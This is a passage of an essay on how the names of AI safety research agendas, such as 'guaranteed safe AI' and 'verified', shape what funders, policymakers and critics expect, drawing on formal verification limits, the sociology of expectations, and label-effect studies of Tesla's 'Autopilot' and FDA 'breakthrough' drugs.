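# How the names of AI safety research agendas shape expectations and criticism

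## What the words "provable", "guaranteed", "verified" and "aligned" claim

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of goals that the systems' makers did not intend. They organise much of their work into agendas, which are lines of research that share a problem and a preferred approach to it. Most agendas have a name, such as "provably safe AI", "guaranteed safe AI", "verified AI" or "AI alignment", which researchers use to present the work to colleagues, funders and the public. Many of these names contain an ordinary English word that also has a technical meaning in logic, engineering standards or machine learning. Readers who know only the ordinary meaning can expect quite different results from the research than readers who know the technical one.

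Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which sets out the programme's thesis, is subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety". ARIA committed £59 million over four years in its launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). In the announcement, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, compared the intended result with the safety assurances that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

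A specialist in mathematical proof reads "guaranteed safety" as a conditional claim. In the body of the thesis, Dalrymple asks for a proof that an AI system satisfies a written requirement, such as an upper limit on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences. The proof holds within mathematical models that teams of humans must audit first. So the specialist expects a number and a list of assumptions that must be true for the number to mean anything. A hypothetical official with no training in logic and an afternoon to rank twenty proposals may well read the same phrase as a warranty, a promise that the system will be safe and that someone will be held responsible if it isn't. English allows both readings, but it would take evidence to show whether real officials read the phrase that way.

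### Five words

A statement is **provable** when someone can derive it from stated axioms by fixed rules of inference. For software and hardware, this is called formal verification. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the use of mathematical reasoning and proof to verify that a system satisfies its desired properties, behaviour or specification. A specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A proof shows only that the system meets its specification, even if the specification leaves out something important. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list can be validly proved to meet it.

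Proof appeals to engineers because it covers every behaviour a program could show, whereas testing covers only the finite set of inputs someone tried. But *Formal verification*, an overview from the professional engineering body IEEE, says that such guarantees "hold unconditionally within the assumptions of the formal model". For a system that acts on its surroundings, those assumptions include a world model, a mathematical description of them. A self-driving car's world model might describe how tyres grip wet asphalt and how pedestrians move. A proof that the car never hits a pedestrian strictly covers only pedestrians who move as the model describes.

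Work on a drone shows how exact the resulting claims are. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes work on vehicle software funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. One team rebuilt a quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that the motor controller will eventually act on any authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the aircraft. The theorem covers only messages that reach the aircraft, so it remains true even if an enemy jams the radio and stops them from arriving. The programme also assumed correct hardware and excluded attackers with physical access. Within those limits, the proofs made the quadcopter much more secure. Before the work began, professional attackers had taken control of it in flight. After the first rebuild, they had six weeks and the full source code, and could not break in.

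In everyday English, proving something means showing beyond doubt that it is true of the world. A mathematical proof is about formal objects, and people have to judge separately how well those objects match the world. "Provable" also means only that a proof can exist, so an agenda for provably safe AI may not yet have proved any AI system safe.

**Guaranteed.** In technical use, a guarantee is a bound, often on a probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written for policymakers as well as researchers, uses the heading "Guaranteed safety by design" both for systems guaranteed to meet their specification and for systems that meet it only with some guaranteed probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also includes asymptotic guarantees, which a system approaches as its computing resources grow. All of these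 bounds on failure hold only if the stated model, specification and assumptions are right.

In ordinary speech, "I guarantee it" means there is no doubt, which is a stronger claim than the mathematical one. A guarantee on a toaster is a seller's promise to repair or replace it. That is weaker in one respect, because it doesn't predict that the toaster will work, but it does make the seller responsible if the toaster fails. A theorem has no such guarantor. Someone who hears "guaranteed safe" may therefore expect certainty and a party who pays, neither of which the mathematics supplies.

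Specialists use **"verified"** in two senses. Formal verification requires proof. In the general engineering sense, NIST's *verification* requires objective evidence that a system fulfils specified requirements, and a good test report can be such evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of checking, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", which excludes unstated needs. Systems engineers therefore pair verification with validation. In SEBoK, a reference work for the profession, *Verification (glossary)* concerns whether the builders built the system right, and *Validation (glossary)* concerns whether they built the right system. A lay reader who sees "verified" probably assumes both.

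The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions of its proofs. They assume that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk for seL4 users, Andronick rejects the inference from "verified" to "0 bugs". She also denies that everyone who downloads seL4 has a verified kernel, since the proofs cover only some configurations. She calls the term "overloaded" because some people use it for a check that a program never divides by zero, and others for a proof that all its possible behaviours match a full specification.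 She is happy to advertise seL4 as "the most verified microkernel", but warns that inappropriate claims will damage its reputation and could have serious consequences in real systems.

**Certified.** ISO's *conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. The vocabulary of the IEC, the electrical standards organisation, adds that a statement of conformity does not of itself afford "contractual or other legal guarantees". In machine learning, "certified robustness" is a mathematical result showing that changes to one input below a certain size will not alter the model's answer. The answer may still be wrong, and a picture that an attacker has already altered to make the model misread it can also be certified.

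*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes that point, shows that attackers can use certificates to construct better attacks, and argues that researchers have underestimated how the framing of these techniques affects non-expert users. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also identify users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness as a security risk. Both arguments deserve to be taken seriously because they come from inside the field, but specialists' opinions about what lay users believe are weaker evidence than measurements of those beliefs.

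**Aligned.** Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what some person or group intends or values, and authors differ on whose intentions and which values. Unlike "provable" or "verified", the word doesn't imply a proof or a check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrow definition, in which a system is aligned when it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends. An aligned system may still fail through incompetence, or do harm on purpose if its developer wants harm. A model that works diligently for the fraudster who built it is aligned by this definition. The paper defines safety separately, as the extent to which a system is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms. In ordinary English, "aligned AI" suggests a system that is on our side, but the technical definition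 leaves open who "we" are and whether the system is competent to help.

### How one in a million becomes three per cent

An example with illustrative figures shows how large the gap in "guaranteed" can be. Suppose a company wants an AI controller to run a chemical plant for a year, and a team proves that the probability of the controller violating its safety specification is at most ε = one in a million. The proof holds only if the world model is right, and engineers who know the plant put the probability that it is wrong at δ = 2%. They also put the probability that the controller will obey the specification but cause some harm it doesn't cover at γ = 1%.

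If harm occurs, then either the controller violated the specification or it did harm without violating it. The probability of harm is therefore no greater than the two probabilities added together:

P(harm) ≤ P(violation) + P(harm without violation)

The last term is γ. To bound the other, split it according to whether the model is right:

P(violation) = P(violation and model right) + P(violation and model wrong)

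When the model is right the proof applies, so the first part is at most ε. When the model is wrong the proof gives no information at all. A cautious engineer has to allow that a violation might then be certain, which makes the second part at most δ, the whole probability that the model is wrong. Putting the pieces back:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ + γ = 0.000001 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.030001

The total is about 3%, some thirty thousand times the figure in the proof. The calculation doesn't require the different kinds of failure to be independent. If another year of work brings ε down to one in a billion, the total is still about 3%, but if a better world model cuts δ from 2% to 1%, the total drops to about 2%.

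The sum is an upper bound on the risk. The true risk might be far below 3%, because a model can be wrong in some respect without the controller ever misbehaving. But the team cannot quote one in a million as the risk of harm. The proof also doesn't supply δ or γ, which come from judgement, field data and validation. If nobody can estimate them, the team cannot honestly put a number on the total.

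The longer a system runs, the harder it is to keep δ small. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which a proof shows that a system meets its specification over n steps, but the model may be wrong with some small probability p at each step. The system then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the model's total chance of error to 2% over a thousand steps, p must be no more than about one in 50,000.

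The developers of seL4 recognise both of the larger terms, without putting numbers on them. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions (δ), which they say are much more likely to cause problems. They also acknowledge, on seL4's proofs page, that users may have expectations of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture (γ).

A conditional guarantee is still useful. Testing also relies on a picture of the world and a notion of harm, either of which may be wrong, and it leaves some cases untested. When assumptions are written down, a sceptic can inspect them. For seL4, that means reading a short list instead of many thousands of lines of code. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the ARIA thesis, Ammann argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need good tools for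 auditing them.

### Results, methods and hopes

Some names describe a result. Calling a particular configuration of seL4 "verified" means that a proof exists, and the name would be false if the proof had a gap. "Formal verification" describes a method, so the name would still be accurate if a team practised it for ten years and proved almost nothing. "Guaranteed safe AI", as the name of an agenda, describes a hope. Nobody can refute it by pointing to today's systems, because it refers to systems that researchers would like to build.

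"Guaranteed", "verified", "certified" and "aligned" are all past participles, the form English uses for finished work, so a newcomer cannot tell from the words alone that "verified microkernel" describes something done while "guaranteed safe AI" describes an ambition. A name can express ambition without this problem. HACMS, the name of a DARPA programme, stands for "high-assurance cyber-military systems". Assurance means justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, and it comes in degrees. A programme that promises high assurance and delivers a fair amount has partly succeeded, but it is harder to say what partial success would be for a guarantee.

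ARIA's wording has varied. One edition of the 2024 thesis has the subtitle "constructing guaranteed safety", and the accessible edition of the same version has "Constructing safety by design". The 2026 title contains neither phrase, and the current programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives the goal as "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety" for code, control systems and models that AI produces. These differences don't establish that ARIA retreated from an overambitious name, because the programme's director and plans also changed over the same period. Ammann attributes the new plans to the speed of AI progress and the fading prospect of timely international agreement on the original scheme. An appendix on "naming change" covers only the labels of the technical areas.

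### Who reads the names, and what they decide

When funders decide which work to start, they see its name but have few results to look at. They have more to go on when they later decide whether to continue, redirect or stop it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts how the agency cancelled a competition for a dedicated machine learning team close to its deadline. He had come to expect that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the capabilities the team was to develop. The agency's technology chief asked why not stop at once, and its chief executive agreed. The meaning of "guaranteed" plays no part in his account. This is one decision, described by one of the people who made it, but it is a reason not to assume that names govern funding decisions throughout.

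Policymakers decide what to require of developers and which research to endorse, so their misreadings of these words can become rules. A legislator who takes "verified" in the general engineering sense might accept a test report where a specialist would expect a proof. One who takes "guaranteed" literally might require certainty, which no engineer can provide.

Critics, including rival researchers, journalists and sceptical engineers, can attack an agenda's name, the work itself, or the work as they imagine it from the name.

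Whether a name changes what readers expect is a separate question from whether it changes the criticism the work receives. For example, officials might ignore the word "guaranteed" and look at the budget, while critics argue about the word for years.

The most direct evidence that names shape expectations would be a label effect, a difference in what readers believe or do that the name alone causes. Experimenters can test for one by giving different groups the same description under different names. Few have done so with the names of AI safety agendas, so much of the evidence comes from labels on other things and from studies of the language in grant proposals. The evidence on criticism is mostly documentary, and consists of recorded reactions to AI safety names and older disputes over terms in computing and safety engineering. One way to sort these criticisms is to ask whether each would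 still stand if the same work had a more modest name. The objection that nobody knows how to specify "harm" in a formal language is about the work, so it would survive any change of title. Adding "conditional" to the title might answer most of the complaint that nothing in the physical world can be guaranteed.

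## Theories of how a name changes expectations

Sorting criticisms by whether they would still apply under a different name assumes that names affect what people expect. Sociologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways this could happen, but there is also a serious case that names matter very little. Almost none of these writers had AI safety agendas in mind, so the predictions about them below are inferences from work on other fields.

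### Promises that become requirements

Researchers who have no product to show raise money by describing a future. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most at this stage, when a technology depends on investors' money but nobody has shown that it is useful. The sociology of expectations studies how such promises affect present decisions, and is the subject of an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

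The subtitle of van Lente's *Forceful Futures* (2000), "From Promise to Requirement", sums up the two steps of the mechanism. First, people treat a statement about a future technology as a reason to act rather than a forecast to check later, and funders and allies join. Once these supporters have committed money, the promise becomes something the researchers owe them.

Suppose a group promises "provably safe" household robots. An official writes "proofs of safety" into the call for proposals, applicants copy the phrase into their milestones, and four years later a review panel asks to see the proofs. By then the group may have done something more useful, such as compiling the first decent record of how robots injure people at home, but the panel's form has no place to report it.

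The theory covers promises made in speeches and market forecasts as well as in names. But people repeat a name without the conditions attached to it in places such as budget lines and ministers' briefings. If the theory is right, funders will tend to judge a "guaranteed safe" programme by whether it has guaranteed anything, however carefully its founding document defined "guaranteed".

This need not end badly. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, mention membrane technology, where promises made from the 1970s onwards made room for research that gradually delivered working functions. However, the Expectations Network's *About the network*, a statement by scholars in this area, describes early hype about new fields in general as often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". One reason for caution about the theory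 is that its case studies come mostly from fields that became prominent, since promises that nobody acted on leave sociologists little to study.

### Names that are useful because they are vague

Rip and Voß use "umbrella term" for a broad name that groups varied research and links it to a goal that funders and policymakers care about. Their main example is nanotechnology. In the 1990s, many scientists who worked at the nanometre scale had no interest in the label and were happy to do materials science or supramolecular chemistry. People now list the scanning tunnelling microscope among the highlights of nanotechnology, but its inventors did not use the word when they accepted their Nobel Prize in 1986.

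In early 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which its supporters justified with talk of a third industrial revolution. Research institutes put "nanotechnology" in their titles, and other governments joined a funding race. Publishers had launched 18 journals in the field by 1998 and 165 by 2010. The word's vagueness helped, because chemists could apply it to their existing work and officials could associate it with economic growth without having to agree on a definition before research was funded.

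Politicians later began to ask what they were getting for the money. A Dutch research consortium had presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications, but its successor had to frame much of its work around energy, water, health and food. The European Commission started to write "nanotechnologies" in the plural, partly because the singular lumped very different things together in debates about risk. Eric Drexler, whose vision of molecular manufacturing had done much to popularise the word, lost control over how it was used. Once the field had a mainstream to protect, scientists began calling his programme science fiction.

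"AI safety" and "alignment" are broad enough to work as Rip and Voß describe, while "formally verified" probably isn't. If they do work this way, researchers will relabel existing projects when funding becomes available, argue over who belongs in the field, and come under pressure to show results that officials can use. Rip and Voß's account can hold even if nobody has a false belief about the research. For example, an official can fund "AI safety" because the name fits a ministerial priority, without expecting any particular system to be safe.

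The same history also shows that a word can do little by itself. Britain's National Initiative on Nanotechnology, which began in 1986, used the same word but failed to interest industry. The later American initiative also had a president's backing, and Mihail Roco, an adviser at the National Science Foundation, had been bringing government agencies together since 1997 to prepare it.

### Wishful names

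Computer scientists have worried more about false beliefs, including their own. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) attacked colleagues for using what he called wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic is the label a programmer gives to part of a program. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains that a wishful one describes what the programmer would like the code to do. McDermott's example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", and so assumes what the research is supposed to establish. He wrote that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether the researcher could persuade anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

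He also gave a real example, an early AI program called the General Problem Solver. He said it caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction", according to its page on C2 Wiki, a programmers' wiki. He thought its makers should have called it the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) extends the complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers had given these tests names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". When programs beat the human scores, headline writers announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, although the tests covered only narrow versions of that skill. AI systems have since become far better at reading, so a wishful name can later become accurate, but at the time the headline writers had only the test scores as evidence.

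In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) use "suggestive definition" for the general pattern in which authors coin a technical term with an appealing everyday meaning and so bring in connotations they haven't argued for. The example nearest to AI safety is "fairness", which machine learning researchers had borrowed, along with other words from law and ethics, for simple statistics about a model's predictions. Lipton and Steinhardt say this confused researchers, who lost sight of the difference between the statistics and the ethical concepts, and misinformed policymakers about how easily engineers could build ethical requirements into software. They add that such a term is hard to undo, because once it has a technical meaning, later authors confuse their readers whether they keep it or replace it.

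The argument about "fair" also applies to "safe" in agenda names. If researchers define "safe" as "satisfies the specification", it predicts that outsiders will read more into the word, and that after some years the researchers will too. The claim that specialists mislead themselves is the boldest part of the account, and it rests on examples chosen by critics. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge a similar difficulty when they note that investors became keen on chatbot companies while researchers were describing chatbots in human terms, and that it may be hard to tell which caused which.

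McDermott criticized the names of existing programs, which differ from the names of research agendas. A loop called UNDERSTAND is already running, and it either does some understanding or doesn't. "Guaranteed safe AI" names something researchers hope to build, so it cannot misdescribe anything in the same way. Lipton and Steinhardt think "artificial intelligence" may suit an academic department as an aspirational name, but they object to such words in technical arguments. McDermott's warning therefore applies fully only when people start to use the agenda's name for what the agenda has produced.

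### Much in the title, little in the text

Some critics more pointedly accuse researchers of choosing names that imply much stronger claims than they defend in the text. They say the strong claim attracts support, but when someone challenges it, the researchers point to the careful definition in the paper. Once the challenger has gone, they return to the strong claim. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a type of medieval castle whose owner farmed the open land and retreated to the tower when attacked.

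Lipton and Steinhardt describe a related problem with mathematics, which they call "mathiness", a word they take from the economist Paul Romer. Authors mix formal and informal statements without saying how they relate, and readers then give a claim more credit because of a theorem that doesn't support it. For example, an AI safety paper might prove a valid theorem about a robot in a simulated kitchen but have a title about safe robots in general.

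The accusation is easier to make than to prove. Careful papers commonly have bold titles, often innocently, because titles are short. To prove it, a critic would have to show that the same group relies on the strong reading when asking for support and on the weak one when answering objections. Even then there may be no deceit, because the person who writes the press release is often not the person who answers the referees.

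Careful wording in the text of a paper may also influence expectations less than its authors hope. Lipton and Steinhardt praise one paper for limiting its claim of human-level performance to a particular image classification task. Popular articles still described image classifiers as surpassing human abilities. If the same holds for safety agendas, adding caveats to the body of a paper will have little effect on people who never open it, and the caveats would have to be in the name to reach them.

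### Readers who look past the name

These theories may overstate the effect of names, because trained readers take the meaning of a term from its definition. Mathematicians call a group, a kind of algebraic structure, "simple" when it has no smaller pieces of a certain sort to divide it by. The group known as the Monster is simple in this sense, but it has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, and mathematicians don't expect it to be easy to study. Many reviewers of AI safety proposals are trained readers, and they also see the budget, the applicants' record and the plan of work.

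Inflated expectations also often come from inflated claims, and changing the name would not remove them. Mitchell recalls a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The name "perceptron" suggests perception but none of the other abilities on that list. Likewise, Elon Musk's 2019 claim that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year was specific enough to mislead listeners without help from a name.

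Results can also override the expectations a name creates. By 1976, McDermott reported, "GPS" had become a colourless term for a rather stupid program that solved puzzles. The term "artificial intelligence" has likewise lost and regained favour with the field's results. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, shortly after the high hopes of the early 1980s had collapsed, she was advised to keep the term off her job applications. After neural networks began to succeed around 2010, it became widespread. The term itself had not changed, so its different effect on readers must have come from the field's record.

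One view is that critics of an AI safety agenda mostly respond to what its researchers say they can do and what they have done, so a new name would not change their objections.

The sceptical position about names is strong, and I think it should be the default for a specialist with a week to read. It is weaker for readers with less time or training. Mitchell acknowledges the reply that terms such as "understands" are only shorthand among experts, but argues that the shorthand can mislead the public and the press, and can unconsciously shape how experts see their own systems. She supports this with examples but no measurements. The advice she received about her job applications is harder for the sceptic to explain. Whoever gave it believed that a hiring committee would think less of the same research if it was called "artificial intelligence". Results may have given the name its bad reputation,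 but after that the name alone could count against new work.

### The case for an ambitious name

If names do have some effect, researchers might reasonably want a bold one. Carrigan (2019), in *The consequences of our expectations*, summarises the sociologist Jens Beckert's view that imagined futures give people a common focus, shape what they do, free them to think beyond present reality, and motivate decisions about resources. A modest name does little of this. A young logician choosing between "guaranteed safe AI" and "bounded-error analysis of learned controllers" can tell from the first name what the work is for. The chemist Richard Smalley made a similar case for boldness in 1999, when he told a US congressional committee that nanotechnology needed someone bold enough to "put a flag in the ground".

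McDermott was strict about labels, but he also thought AI could make progress only by exploring weird ideas. If researchers used only names that described what they had already achieved, they might have trouble recruiting anyone to explore such ideas.

Defenders of ambitious names can add that such names make failure visible. Anyone could see that the General Problem Solver did not solve problems in general. If it had been called a Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher, it would have lived up to its name as soon as it ran. By the same reasoning, if a "guaranteed safe" programme has produced no guarantee after ten years, its researchers will have to explain why.

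Past cases weaken the argument that an ambitious name exposes failure. Rip and Voß report Kornelia Konrad's research on the "information superhighway", a popular phrase for digital networks in the early 1990s. Government agencies and cities invested in projects under that name. When the projects failed, the backers blamed particular circumstances and invested in more projects. Researchers can also redefine the goal. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that "reading comprehension", once a grand challenge of AI, had come to mean accurate predictions on specific datasets, and that such redefinitions can conceal a lack of progress. An ambitious name exposes failure only if someone has defined failure in advance, and a dull name with clear milestones would do that just as well.

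When a failure does become visible, it can harm people who promised nothing. A researcher who chooses a bold name therefore risks other researchers' reputations as well as their own. In 1984 McDermott imagined funding for AI collapsing after autonomous vehicles failed to arrive, with everybody hurriedly renaming their research projects. He called this an AI winter, and one set in about five years later.

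There is a good case that ambitious names help with recruitment and coordination, but only a weak one that they help with accountability, which a funder or critic would care about most.

### The renaming test

McDermott's advice to give a program a meaningless name, such as G0034, also suggests a way to test criticism. An objection passes this renaming test if it would still apply to the same work under a more modest name.

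In the household robot example, researchers on the agenda "Provably Safe Home Robotics" prove that a robot arm never exceeds a certain force when it touches a person, given a model of how people move about a kitchen. One critic says the model was built from recordings of adults, so the proof doesn't cover a toddler who runs under the arm. This objection would hold even if the agenda were renamed "Force Limits for Robot Arms under a Model of Adult Movement", because the toddler would still be in danger if a family with small children bought the robot.

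Another critic says that no home robot can be provably safe, because somebody could always trip over it in the dark. This objection fails under the new name, because the researchers claim only to limit the force of an arm.

An objection that fails the test can still be right. If parents bought the robot because of the word "safe", the critic who talked about tripping has found a real fault, and the remedy is a better name. The test shows which remedy to ask for, but not whether anybody was misled.

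The test changes only the name and keeps the claims in the text. If the researchers' abstract says that their robots cannot hurt anyone, an objection to that claim passes the test, and the researchers have to correct the abstract. A name can also change the work over time. The Dutch nanotechnologists ended up with different research themes partly because of what politicians had come to expect from the field. If an agenda had been given a modest name from the start, its researchers might have hired different people and proved different theorems. The assumption that the work would be the same under another name is therefore reasonable for an existing paper but doubtful for a decade of research.

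### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate some of these accounts. Readers would all see the same description of a research programme, headed "guaranteed safe AI" for half of them and "conditional safety bounds for AI" for the rest, and say what they think the researchers will deliver. If McDermott and Lipton and Steinhardt are right, readers will expect more under the first heading, and so will some specialists. Those who think that informed readers look past names should expect the difference to shrink towards zero as readers gain training and time. If it persisted among specialists who had read the full text, that would be strong evidence against their view. To test for the effect of an umbrella term, the experiment could also measure how many officials, from how many departments, consider the programme relevant to their own goals.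 Studies of grant language come close to testing some of these predictions.

A promise takes years to become a requirement, so evidence of the change would have to come from records. A historian could compare a programme's original call for proposals with its renewal reviews to see whether the panel asked for what the name suggested or what the milestones specified. The comparison would also need to include programmes with modest names. If panels hold those programmes to equally ambitious standards because of something else, such as a director's speech, then the name does not explain the standards.

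One could test the charge that researchers claim much but defend little by comparing what they wrote to funders with what they wrote in reply to critics, and checking whether the key word changes meaning. Arguments over "provable security" in cryptography have produced many such documents.

The best test of whether a name affects criticism would be an agenda that changed its name and nothing else. If complaints then became less frequent or changed subject, that would suggest critics had been responding to the name rather than the work. Such cases are hard to find because people tend to rename a programme when they are already changing it. ARIA's retitling of its Safeguarded AI thesis came with a new director and new plans, so a drop in criticism could be due to the title, the director, the plans or something else.

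## Experiments on how the public reads labels

Researchers have tested whether labels affect the public in experiments on cars, medicines, decision-making software, climate change and road crashes. None of the experiments below used the name of an AI safety agenda or the words "guaranteed", "verified" or "aligned", but they give some idea of how large a label effect can be. Several found no effect where researchers looked for one.

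### Names for driver-assistance systems

Many new cars can stay in a lane while holding a set speed and distance from the car in front. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the driver has to watch the road whenever it is on. Manufacturers choose their own names for these systems. In *What's in a Name* (2017), Abraham, Reimer and colleagues used an online survey to study how such names relate to what people expect of the car. *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (2018), a white paper from MIT's AgeLab by Mehler, Reimer and colleagues, cites that study as evidence that consumers assign too much responsibility to the automation based on its name alone.

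The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, measured the effect in a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers, which Teoh (2020) describes in *What's in a name?*. Interviewers asked each driver about two names, chosen at random from those of five Level 2 systems. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), drivers heard the name but not the brand, and got no description of the system. They were asked whether certain actions, such as taking their hands off the wheel, would be safe while using it. IIHS published the figure for Autopilot and an upper limit for the other four names. InsideEVs' *IIHS* and Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* give the figures for three of those four.

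| Name (maker) | Share who thought hands-free driving safe |
|---|---|
| Autopilot (Tesla) | 48% |
| ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | 33% |
| Super Cruise (Cadillac) | 27% |
| Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) | 21% |
| Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | 33% or less |

About 800 people answered for each name, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points. The gaps are much larger. The effect of the name is the gap between systems rather than the full 48%, because a fifth of drivers thought hands-free driving was safe even with a system called Traffic Jam Assist. Only 6% thought they could safely take a nap while using "Autopilot", against 3% for the other systems.

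The drivers also underestimated one system. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, since it used a camera to check that they were looking at the road. Yet only 27% of respondents thought hands-free driving was safe with it. Respondents who had only the name to go on were guessing, and "Autopilot" led them to overestimate what the system could do.

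One weakness of the survey is that Autopilot was already a well-known product by 2018, so some respondents must have been thinking of Tesla's advertising or Elon Musk's statements rather than the word itself. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* avoided this problem by using two invented names, "AutonoDrive" and "DriveAssist", for one real system, which 90 drivers learned about and then drove. But training for the "AutonoDrive" group emphasised what the system could do, while training for the "DriveAssist" group emphasised its limits. Pairing the name with matching training is realistic, because a company that picks a bold name usually describes its product boldly too, but it means that any difference between the groups could come from the training rather than the name.

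We also can't infer how someone will drive from what they believe is safe. IIHS mentions fatal crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Those drivers could learn from the car itself and from a manual that called the steering function "hands-on", and nobody knows whether they would have been more careful with a system called Driving Assistant Plus. Teoh found that drivers would consult a variety of sources about how to use a Level 2 system, and concluded that the name is one piece of information among others.

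### How California's case against Tesla ended

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to Tesla's marketing claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That objection passes the renaming test because the claim would be just as false about a system with a dull name.

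After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department had adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. The department permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed in February that there would be no suspension.

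Tesla nevertheless sued to overturn the finding. The company argues that the DMV produced no evidence that any California consumer was actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without being warned repeatedly that the car is not autonomous (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

The judge had not relied on that kind of evidence. She held that the DMV can regulate vehicle advertising without showing that a particular advertisement deceived anybody, and Daily Dot's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot" as misleading* quotes her on what a "reasonable consumer" would likely believe. Her finding is so a legal judgement about what the words mean to an imagined reader. Tesla's reply is a version of the sceptical view that people disregard a name when they have a definition. The IIHS survey doesn't show which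 of them is right, because its respondents heard the names without the warnings, whereas Tesla's customers got both.

Customers who sued as a group have had more trouble. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did so because nothing proved that all the customers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to consider the question.

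Tesla has since begun using the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports. Comparing European and American drivers would mix the effect of the name with a difference in the product, because the version that Dutch regulators approved in April is more restrictive than the American one. The new name also doesn't change Musk's own claims about the cars, which critics call unfounded.

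### "Breakthrough" drugs

Medicine provides a cleaner test that closely resembles the case of "guaranteed". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" when preliminary evidence suggests that it may be a substantial improvement on existing treatments for a serious condition. A drug can meet the agency's criteria before anyone knows whether it extends lives, but most people outside the agency take "breakthrough" to mean something that has already happened.

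Krishnamurti and colleagues tested the word "breakthrough" in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). According to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015), the researchers recruited 597 Americans online and randomly gave each of them one of five descriptions of a drug for metastatic lung cancer, based on a real FDA announcement. The control version gave the facts, including that the drug met the breakthrough criteria, without using the term. One version added the word "promising" and another added "breakthrough". The remaining two added an explanation that the drug's approval was conditional, worded either tentatively ("may be contingent") or definitely ("is contingent").

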